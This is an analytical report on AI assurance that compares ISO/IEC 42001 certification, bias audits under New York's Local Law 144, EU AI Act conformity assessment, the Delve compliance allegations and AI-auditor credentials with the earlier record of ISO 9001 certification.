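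Sepeng and colleagues approached ten accredited certification bodies, but only three took part, so the study can't show how widespread any of this is. Three are still enough to show that accreditation does not make audits uniform. Many auditors in South Africa freelance for several certification bodies and have to follow the instructions of whichever one hired them. The same auditor might therefore examine the same factory differently depending on which certification body the factory chose.

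## What is sold as AI assurance today?

A company that wants to show its AI can be trusted can get a certificate for how it manages AI, pay someone to test a particular system, or buy software and advice to help it prepare. Firms sell all of these as AI assurance, though they support very different claims. The certificates follow ISO 9001 closely, and the company being examined usually chooses and pays the examiner, as in ISO 9000 certification.

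Suppose the valve maker wants software that ranks job applicants. It can't judge for itself whether the software is accurate or fair, so it asks the developer for evidence. The developer might have paid for any of these:

| Product | Who usually buys and pays | Evidence examined | What the document asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The developer | Policies, risk and impact assessments, records, interviews | The developer's management system meets the standard, within a stated scope |
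| Bias audit | The developer, or an employer that uses the software | The software's results for different groups of people | How those results differed in the data tested |
| Performance or security test | The developer, sometimes a large customer | The software's outputs, sometimes the model and its training data | How the software did on those tests |
| Outside assessment under EU law | The developer | Quality management system and technical documentation | The software meets the legal requirements |
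| Self-assessment under EU law | The developer, in staff time | The same | The developer declares that it meets them |
| Governance software and consultancy | The developer | Whatever the developer enters or shows | Usually nothing that outsiders can rely on |

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI with the same structure as ISO 9001. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) explains that the requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The valve maker's quality manager would recognise most of this, including the internal audits and the management review. A firm that already has an ISO 9001 system can extend it to AI without starting again.

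The main additions are two assessments. In the risk assessment, the company works out what could go wrong with its AI and how much it would matter. The developer of the hiring software might list the risk that its program marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. The developer estimates how likely and how serious this is, compares the result with risk criteria it has set itself, and decides what to do, such as testing each new version for the fault. Annex A of the standard lists controls to consider, covering areas such as data quality and testing. The developer records which controls it applies and why it leaves out the others.

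ISO 9001 is mostly about customers, who can complain or go elsewhere. A job applicant rejected with the help of an AI system isn't the developer's customer and may never learn that software was involved. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore requires an impact assessment, in which the developer considers what its system could do to individuals, to groups such as older workers, and to society. The developer must then take the results into account in its risk assessment.

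The audit is much like an ISO 9001 audit. If the developer promised to test every version but skipped two, the auditor records a nonconformity.

Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have certificates, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. CEPA says the certificates appeal to corporate customers because an outside auditor has looked at how the company manages AI. One might have explained the appeal of ISO 9001 in much the same way in 1990. Some companies also seem to value the management system itself. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company in London, told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy.

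Any worldwide total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is an estimate, with the same weaknesses as the ISO 9001 counts. CEPA reports that UKAS first accredited a certification body for the standard, BSI, in January 2026, more than two years after the standard was published. Certificates issued before then could not carry UKAS accreditation, though some may have carried accreditation from another country's accreditation body.

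### Why a certificate does not show that a system is safe

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a maximum error rate or any other pass mark for an AI system. An auditor can ask whether a developer tested its hiring software, for example, and what it did about the results, but the developer decides which results are acceptable. The developer also chooses which activities the certificate covers. CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certificates for parts of their AI operations. A customer therefore has to check whether the certificate covers the product it is buying.

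An accident in October 2023 shows how much a management audit could miss. Another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by the American company Cruise. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over, with the pedestrian still underneath it. According to Surve and colleagues, the taxi did not keep track of where the pedestrian was, its software chose a dangerous response, and remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre ended. Investigators also criticised how the company communicated and reported the incident.

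ISO/IEC 42001 came out two months after the accident, so the accident is not evidence about certified companies. An auditor working to the standard could have noticed weak rules for reporting incidents, but would have been much less likely to discover that the taxi would drive off with someone beneath it. Discovering that would take a simulation or a track test.

Surve and colleagues also ran a mock audit of an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They turned the standard's clauses into 159 questions and rated both whether the company met each requirement and how thoroughly it carried out, monitored and improved the practice. The company met the requirement on 89.9 percent of the items, but only 34.3 percent of those were rated as high assurance. That share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 percent under other definitions of high assurance. The researchers made up both the company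 and its records, so these figures don't measure how real companies perform. The exercise does show how a clean audit could hide large differences in how well a company does the work, as ISO 9001 audits did.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has supplemented ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, for AI. The supplement is intended for certification bodies and the accreditation bodies that assess them (ISO, 2025). *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, sets out many of the supplement's clauses.

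ISO/IEC 42006 widens the existing ban on consultancy. Certification bodies may not sell their ISO/IEC 42001 clients any consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. A certifier therefore can't certify the hiring-software developer's AI management system while acting as its outside data protection officer. It can't carry out the developer's internal audits either, even if it calls them inspections or assessments.

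These rules address part of Feltham's complaint about gap analyses and courses. A certifier may visit a client before the audit only to settle the scope and judge whether the client is ready. It may not recommend specific solutions or use the visit to justify a shorter audit, which rules out most of what a client would want from a gap analysis. A certifier may teach courses that are open to the public if the content is generic and publicly available, but it may not teach in-house courses for a particular organisation under this exemption.

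ISO/IEC 42006 also sets requirements for auditors' knowledge. Every member of the team must understand AI, management systems and auditing, but members can divide the technical knowledge of the client's activity among themselves. For the hiring software, one auditor might know language processing and another recruitment. If there are signs of serious harm to people, the team as a whole must be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed. But each certification body sets the required depth for much of this knowledge, so standards of AI expertise could vary between certifiers, as audit instructions did in South Africa.

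The supplement requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The cover is for damage caused by failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and expressly excludes product liability, so it would not pay a rejected job applicant merely because the hiring software was faulty.

None of this changes who chooses and pays the certifier, or stops consultants from informally steering clients towards a lenient one.

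### Tests of a particular system

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups. If the hiring software shortlists 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, women's selection rate is 0.7 times men's. The auditor can report that ratio along with the data behind it. That result is much more specific than a management-system certificate, but it doesn't show whether the software picks good employees, or whether the ratio would be the same among the valve maker's applicants.

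Other tests measure how accurate a system is, how well it handles unusual inputs, or how easily an attacker can manipulate it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a BSI service that examines algorithms, models and datasets to check that a system performs as intended. The service uses an international document, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias consistently. A few specialist organisations test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, often with the developer's cooperation.

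How much a tester can find out depends on the access the client gives it. If it has only the finished product, it can feed in invented applications and compare the rankings. If it also has the training data, it can check whether older applicants were missing from that data. Assurance firms told the UK government that lack of access to information was an obstacle. Clients may withhold information to protect commercial secrets, because they don't realise how risky their systems are, or because they fear that sharing too much would put their security at risk.

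In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe the whole assessment of a program that reads emotions from faces. It was originally built for an art installation in which the audience's expressions change the course of a film. They rebuilt the program and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. At first they could not judge its fairness properly, because the data included too little information about race, age and other characteristics. They found new data and improved the program. Technical testing also found further problems, including uneven performance, that a review of the documents alone could have missed.

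The final version met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, two of its six dimensions. Autischer and colleagues both improved the program and assessed it themselves, so an outside assessor might have been less satisfied. Their experience is still a good argument for testing, because the work improved the program and produced much of the documentation an auditor would ask for.

### Software and advice

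Much of what firms sell around these certificates and tests never reaches the customers of the company seeking the certificate. A governance platform might list the company's AI systems, provide templates for impact assessments, and store the records an auditor will want. Consultants do much the same work as they did for ISO 9001. The company seeking the certificate pays for all of this.

The UK government considers the quality of AI assurance products and services unclear. It cites the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, which reported that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. That is an upper figure for possible harm and does not show how many tools have hurt anyone. Still, a poor tool can do more damage than an unused quality manual if it leads a company to believe that a biased system is fair.

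### How large is the market?

The UK government estimates that 524 companies sell AI assurance in the country, employing about 12,500 people. It puts their gross value added at £1.01 billion in 2024. (Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy to produce it, so it is smaller than sales.) The average company therefore has about 24 employees and adds about £1.9 million in value.

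These averages are a poor guide to the typical firm, because a large consultancy with an AI practice and a five-person testing company each count as one firm. Specialist and independent firms are a small part of the total. The government says that third-party assurance firms make up "a relatively small portion" of the market, so most of the £1.01 billion can't come from independent checks. It also cites an estimate that 161 assurance firms are based in the UK, which suggests that many of the 524 are foreign.

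The government's forecast for 2035 is over £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30 percent a year for eleven years. The forecast depends on removing the barriers to wider use of AI, and it appears in a document meant to promote the industry. ISO 9001 certification grew comparably fast in the 1990s, so such growth is possible. But it would not show that the products were good.

### When EU law requires an outside assessor

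The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including accuracy, human oversight and risk management. Developers must assess whether their systems meet these requirements, or have someone else do it, before selling them. These rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules.

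The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A developer that has sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can go on selling the same model unchanged without any assessment.

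Most of the uses in Annex III don't need an outside assessor. According to *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act's assessment rules, the developer follows a procedure called internal control for every category except biometrics. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the developer to check its own quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirm that it developed the system as documented. The hiring software is subject to internal control, so the valve maker would receive the developer's own declaration. If the valve maker wanted an outside opinion, it would have to ask for one, and the developer might well offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

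That could lead to the same confusion as in the early 1990s, when exporters wrongly believed they needed an ISO 9000 certificate to sell in Europe. Autischer and colleagues point out that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act, because the standard applies to the organisation, while the Act sets requirements for each system.

For biometric systems, which include emotion recognition, the developer may assess itself only if it has fully applied either harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has officially recognised for the purpose) or common specifications, which the Commission can issue instead. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. The developer can normally choose any notified body, so it has the same power over its assessor as an ISO 9001 client. But if the system is for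 police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a public supervisory authority must assess it.

AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires. Where that law lets manufacturers assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards, they can still do so if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the AI. The 2026 amendments clarify that adding AI to a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body. They also move machinery out of this part of the Act and require the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

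Notified bodies for these products can assess the AI in them under their existing approvals if the bodies have already been found to meet some of the AI Act's requirements. They must still apply for approval under the Act by 28 January 2028.

### The European quality-management standard

The first European standard written to support the Act is another management-system standard. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a July announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes the standard as requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the Commission recognised EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026. Developers that follow the standard can now presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

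Those are mainly the requirements of Article 17, on quality management, according to EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), a notice from Estonia's standards body. Other articles cover accuracy, data and human oversight, and CEN-CENELEC is still developing the related standards. EN 18286 alone therefore does not let the developer of a biometric system assess its own compliance. Unless the remaining standards or common specifications are ready before December 2027, every developer of a new biometric system will need a notified body to do the assessment.

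EN 18286 overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but neither can replace the other. CEPA expects companies to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for its commercial value and EN 18286 for its legal effect. Large companies can afford both, but small ones may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing how the European standards are written. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more transparency from the organisations that write them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

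## Have the same faults already appeared in AI assurance?

Some of the same faults have appeared in AI assurance, though the evidence is uneven. New York City's law on hiring software is the best-documented case. Researchers and state auditors found that employers chose their own auditors and that officials rarely checked the results. The case of Delve, a start-up that sells security compliance, looks more like the trade in undeserved ISO certificates, but it rests on accusations. There is almost no evidence yet about ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

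### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people for a job or a promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guidance page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it.

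The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool puts through, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) calls the result the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined.

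Suppose the pump maker has a factory in Brooklyn, and its hiring software screens 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Put through | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 84 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 150 | 42 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 140 | 28 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Native American women | 10 | 1 | 10% | May be left out |

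Grouping applicants only by sex gives women a ratio of 0.85, and grouping them only by race gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.83. The software puts Black women through at two thirds of the rate for white men, but this is visible only in the combined categories.

The auditor may leave out the Native American women because they make up less than 2 percent of the applicants. This is statistically reasonable, since one more success would double their ratio from 0.33 to 0.67, but it means the audits reveal least about the smallest groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined published audits and found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios on these grounds, mostly for indigenous groups.

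Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the pump maker could publish its 0.67 and keep using the software without breaking that law, though it might still face a discrimination claim under another.

How much readers can learn from an impact ratio depends on the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also exclude some of its past data, such as data from particular periods, if it discloses the exclusion. Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, and neither they nor the auditors they hire can usually see the vendor's model or training data.

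The law does require the auditor to be independent. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* gives the text of the rule, which disqualifies anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. Consultants therefore can't audit their own advice. But the employer still hires the auditor, as the valve maker hires its certification body, and can hire a different one next year.

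### Why a missing audit could mean anything

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. They counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

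Even that figure may be too high for employers in general, because some employers in the sample were found through an earlier search for published audits. The rest were mainly large internship providers and companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

The study doesn't show that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies lease the same software. One gives its score a weight of 50 percent, the interview 30 percent and experience 20 percent, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and the interview 40 percent each and experience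 20 percent, so it doesn't. Applicants can't see the weights, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

An employer with no audit on its website may therefore have no such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the software it has. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and not published the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others should have. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

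A job seeker can infer little from the fact that an employer has not published an audit. In a hypothetical group of 100 employers, 30 use software that the law covers, and 6 of those 30 publish an audit. The other 24 should have published one but did not, and they are among the 94 employers without a published audit. The chance that an employer without one uses such software is therefore about 26 percent (24 of 94), hardly lower than the 30 percent the job seeker would have assumed before looking.

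The published results may also be unrepresentative. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit trade said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer in New York had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked why.

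Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, while a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.67 as evidence in a discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues think some lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is the smaller risk. They can't prove that employers suppressed bad results, since the same pattern would appear if the employers that posted audits had better software. But the auditors' accounts make suppression the more likely explanation.

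In New York, so few employers publish an audit that lacking one carries no stigma. This is almost the opposite of the credential inflation seen with ISO 9001, where certificates became so common that holding one did little to distinguish a firm and lacking one looked bad. But the public record is incomplete in both cases, because a firm that fails an ISO 9001 audit and gives up leaves no public trace either.

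The law may still have done some good. One employer told the researchers that it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law's best chance of changing the industry is to make employers pause and measure what their tools do. That would resemble what happened at the ISO 9000 firms that gained from preparing for a certificate, whether or not the certificate was informative to anyone else. But an employer that gives up its software goes back to human reviewers, whom nobody audits and who may be more or less biased than the software.

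### Who checked the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, so its role is roughly that of an accreditation body in ISO 9001 certification. It did not want to be an expert regulator of AI. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that it was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. The department had received few complaints about the law and was taking an "education-first approach".

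In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

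Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for several. But researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found that the 32 companies had published audits, so these were probably among the more conscientious employers in the city. The review could not cover employers that had published nothing.

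The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three quarters of their calls about hiring software never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants also seldom know that software has ranked them, let alone whether it needed an audit. The small number of complaints the department received is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

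The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused the steps most relevant to null compliance: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process to look for unreported violations, and committing to investigate everything the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to search for violations on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

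DLA Piper is a law firm, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits, so both firms gain business if employers fear enforcement. This is a reason to be careful with their forecasts of a crackdown, but their accounts of the Comptroller's findings agree.

The forecasts look more plausible than they did in January. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. These changes make penalties under Local Law 144 more likely, but a second count of published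 audits would better show whether employers have responded.

The Comptroller's repeat inspection resembles Boeing's visits to certified suppliers. But in New York the weak checks were done by a public body, which earned nothing from being lenient. It lacked staff, expertise and perhaps motivation, and removing a conflict of interest would not have provided any of these.

### The allegations against Delve

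Delve, founded in 2023, sells software meant to get companies through security and privacy audits quickly. It raised $32 million in July 2025. One of its main products helps companies with SOC 2, an American scheme in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls and issues a report for the company to show customers. Although SOC 2 is not AI assurance, AI governance platforms have a similar business model, in which the software supplies policies and stores evidence, and an outside auditor signs at the end.

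In March 2026, deepdelver, an anonymous author who claims to work for one of Delve's clients, accused Delve of faking compliance. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) alleges that the company gave hundreds of clients essentially identical reports, and that it drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence. The audit firms then allegedly signed the reports without checking. According to deepdelver, Delve told clients that American accountants did the work, but nearly all the clients went through two firms that operated from India behind American shell companies.

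By the author's account, Delve denied the allegations when clients asked about them and blamed jealous competitors. The allegations come from an anonymous article by a dissatisfied customer, not from a court or regulator. The evidence is stronger for what the platform offered a client, which the author could see, than for what the auditors did and what Delve's managers intended, which the author had to infer, partly from leaked documents.

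The detailed first-hand account describes minutes for board meetings that had not taken place, ten standard risks for a client to adopt as its risk assessment, and a public web page that listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system, but the client had only run an automated scan. The author admits that colleagues adopted policies they knew to be untrue because they had no time to rewrite them. People rarely invent such admissions about their own employer, though an anonymous author risks less by doing so.

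The price is a warning sign too. According to deepdelver, Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000 when the client threatened to go to a competitor. For that it offered the SOC 2 report, certification to the information security standard ISO 27001, and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, Delve would have been charging only $30 an hour for it.

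Similar wording in the allegedly identical reports is weak evidence of fraud, because auditors who check the same controls at similar companies will naturally write much of the same text. It would be much worse if the conclusions were written before the evidence existed, because then the audit could not have affected them. Anyone with the leaked files could test this by comparing the dates of the drafts and the evidence.

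If the allegations are true, the case combines several faults seen in ISO 9000 certification. The forms that a client accepts with a click would be the equivalent of a consultant's stock manual, and the reports would be close to the paper-only certificates that interviewees described in China. The audit firms would also have had the same reason to be lenient as a certifier that relies on one consultant for referrals.

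If the allegations are true, two features of the Delve case would be new. First, Delve's clients received invented records, and some may have believed that they were secure, whereas the firms Boiral studied in Quebec mostly tidied up genuine records, and their managers knew how much of the system was for show. Second, one bad template in a software platform can reach every client at once, while a careless consultant could mislead only as many firms as they had time to visit.

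### Research that names no auditor and no standard

Academic work on AI auditing shows that the field is far from agreeing on what an audit is. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and selected 58 about audits that look beyond the model, at how the parts of an AI system work together or how people use it. Such an audit might check whether doctors follow a diagnostic program's advice when they should not. They started from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and which they attribute largely to failures of the kind these audits are meant to find.

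Researchers compared the 58 documents with what aviation expects of an audit. More than half did not specify an auditor's role, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly three quarters took an internal approach, often because only insiders had access to the data and the model. The documents proposed more than 28 ways of auditing, aimed at 33 different qualities. Some also measured the wrong thing. One paper claimed to audit systems for diagnosing skin cancer but reported only the accuracy of the underlying models.

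These figures describe research papers, not the audits that companies buy. About two thirds of the documents proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024, less than a year after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, and left ISO's own standards out of the review. A similar search today would probably find more references to standards.

The nearest ISO parallel is the variation in audit quality, but the cause is different. Certifiers in South Africa audited differently even though they worked from the same standard and guidelines, whereas the researchers in this review had no common standard. One advantage is that buyers are less likely to treat two AI audits as equivalent than two ISO 9001 certificates.

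Better-known tools have problems too. The World Privacy Forum's 2023 report *Risky Analysis* reviewed only 18 AI governance tools and found faults in seven, which is the source of the 38 percent figure that the UK government cites. The reviewers counted a tool as faulty if it mentioned, recommended or used a method they considered unsuitable. The tools were mostly frameworks and guides from governments and international organisations, not products that firms sell.

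One of those methods was the four-fifths rule, which comes from American employment law. The reviewers objected to tools that applied it outside that field. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio within the field, so the objection doesn't apply there in the same way, though Wright and colleagues call the 0.8 threshold arbitrary even there. The review is fair evidence that respectable bodies recommend questionable measures, but not of what share of commercial tools are faulty.

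### The comparison that nobody has made

Nobody seems to have tested whether companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have safer or fairer AI than similar companies without one. Until someone does, any claim that the standard works, or that it is mere paperwork, is a guess based on other standards.

The study would be hard to do. The early certificate holders include Microsoft, Google and AWS, which already had large compliance departments, so the selection problem would arise here too. The study would also be slow. If researchers followed developers for three years after certification, as Corbett and colleagues did with manufacturers, they would have to follow a developer certified at the end of 2024 until the end of 2027. By then the developer may have replaced its AI system several times.

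Finding an outcome to measure is harder still, because AI developers publish few comparable figures about errors or harm. New York's impact ratios are among the few, and researchers could in principle check whether certified vendors' hiring tools have better ratios than other vendors' tools. But if employers publish mainly the good results, nearly every tool will score above 0.8 and the comparison will show no difference, whether or not certification helps.

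Smaller studies would be quicker. Two audit teams could examine the same AI system without seeing each other's results, which would show how much the findings depend on the auditor. Researchers could also interview engineers at certified AI companies away from the office, as Boiral did with factory employees, and ask whether anyone uses the risk assessments between audits.

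## What does the record predict for AI governance courses and credentials?

Credentials for people who audit or manage AI will probably become less informative, as ISO 9001 certificates seem to have done, if employers start asking for them by name while people can still earn them with a few days' study and a multiple-choice exam. Practical exams, examiners with no stake in selling the course, and retesting every few years would reduce this risk. The main credentials on sale in 2026 have only some of these safeguards.

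### Four things a credential can prove

Suppose the valve maker's quality manager, who once took an ISO 9001 lead-auditor course, now wants to audit AI developers. The available certificates look alike but are evidence of very different things.

Proof of attendance is the weakest credential. NobleProg, a training company, gives everyone who attends its ISO/IEC 42001 lead-auditor course an attestation worth 31 professional development credits. The attestation shows that someone took the course, but not what they learned.

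A personal certification also requires an exam. Passing shows that the manager could answer enough questions about a published list of topics on one day. Some certifications also require work experience or a promise to follow a code of ethics.

An accredited certification adds a check on the examiner. ISO/IEC 17024 is the standard for bodies that certify people, as ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify management systems. TRECCERT, a certification body accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, says assessors check that the exam is secure, reliable and based on a job analysis, that the process is impartial, and that holders must renew. Accreditation is good evidence that the exam is sound, but a sound exam can't show what the quality manager will do when a client objects to a finding.

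When a profession requires a licence to practise, the law forbids anyone without a licence to do the work. The UK government lists teaching, dentistry and law among the regulated professions. A licence need not prove more knowledge than a hard exam does, but losing it can end a career, so a licensed auditor would have more reason to resist a client or employer who wanted a finding removed. None of the AI credentials described below is a licence. The *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report* from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, calls for registration to be a condition of every public-sector technology role, which would come close to licensing part of the market.

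Company certificates and personal credentials are easy to confuse because they share a name. "ISO/IEC 42001 certification" usually means the certificate a company gets after an audit, but APMG International's *About ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* offers individuals an entry-level credential "in just 3 days". A pump maker that sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a consultant's profile could easily take it for more than that.

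### What is on sale in 2026

The five-day lead-auditor course used for ISO 9000 is now offered for AI. PECB, a company that certifies professionals, teaches its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* course over four days and holds an exam on the fifth. Two other widely advertised credentials don't require a course. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) for people who manage AI risks inside organisations. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, offers Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA).

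The details of PECB's exam and grades come from two resellers, OffSeq and NobleProg (*PECB ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor*). The details for the other two credentials come mainly from their issuers, IAPP (*AIGP Exam* and *AIGP Candidate Handbook*) and ISACA (*How to get AAIA certified* and *Advanced in AI Audit Exam Candidate Guide*).

| Credential | Entry requirements | Exam | Price | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
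| PECB lead auditor | For the course, a basic understanding of the standard and of AI; for the full title, five years' work (two in AI) and 300 hours of auditing | 80 multiple-choice questions, open book, 3 hours | Included in the course fee | Every three years, with further training and $120 a year |
| IAPP AIGP | None | 100 multiple-choice questions, 2¾ hours | $649 for members, $799 for others | Every two years, with 20 credits of further education and a fee or membership |
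| ISACA AAIA | A current qualification in IT audit, internal audit or accountancy | 90 multiple-choice questions, 2½ hours | $459 for members, $599 for others, plus $50 to apply | Every three years, with 10 hours of AI education a year |

PECB's pass mark of 70 percent is less demanding than it sounds. If each of the 80 questions had four possible answers, a candidate who knew 48 and guessed the rest would get 8 more right on average, which is just enough to pass. Candidates can also look things up during the exam. But PECB reserves its higher titles for people with experience, and a senior lead auditor needs ten years' work and 1,000 hours of auditing. Because people with very different experience may have passed the same exam, an employer has to read the title closely to know what a PECB certificate proves.

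ISACA's entry rule does more to keep out people who can't audit. Only 21 percent of its exam covers audit tools and techniques, since candidates should already know how to audit. ISACA says it accepted three qualifications at first and soon added six more. This enlarged the market but didn't necessarily lower the standard, because most of the additions were foreign equivalents of the American accountancy qualification it already accepted.

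The AIGP is easier to enter. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* advises at least 30 hours of study and says that candidates don't need to buy its courses or textbooks to pass. The same page says that ANAB, an American accreditation body, recognises IAPP's certifications under an ISO standard. But IAPP's *Certification Candidate Handbook* (2025) explains that this accreditation covers four privacy credentials and not the AIGP, which IAPP says it runs under the same policies. The handbook also says the AIGP shows that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in AI, which an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions can't show.

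TRECCERT announced in 2026 that its ISO/IEC 42001 lead-auditor and lead-implementer certifications were the first for that standard to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, also by ANAB. They cost €519 each as an introductory offer and €699 normally, about as much as the unaccredited AIGP. If that price lasts, cost is not a good reason for a large issuer to stay unaccredited.

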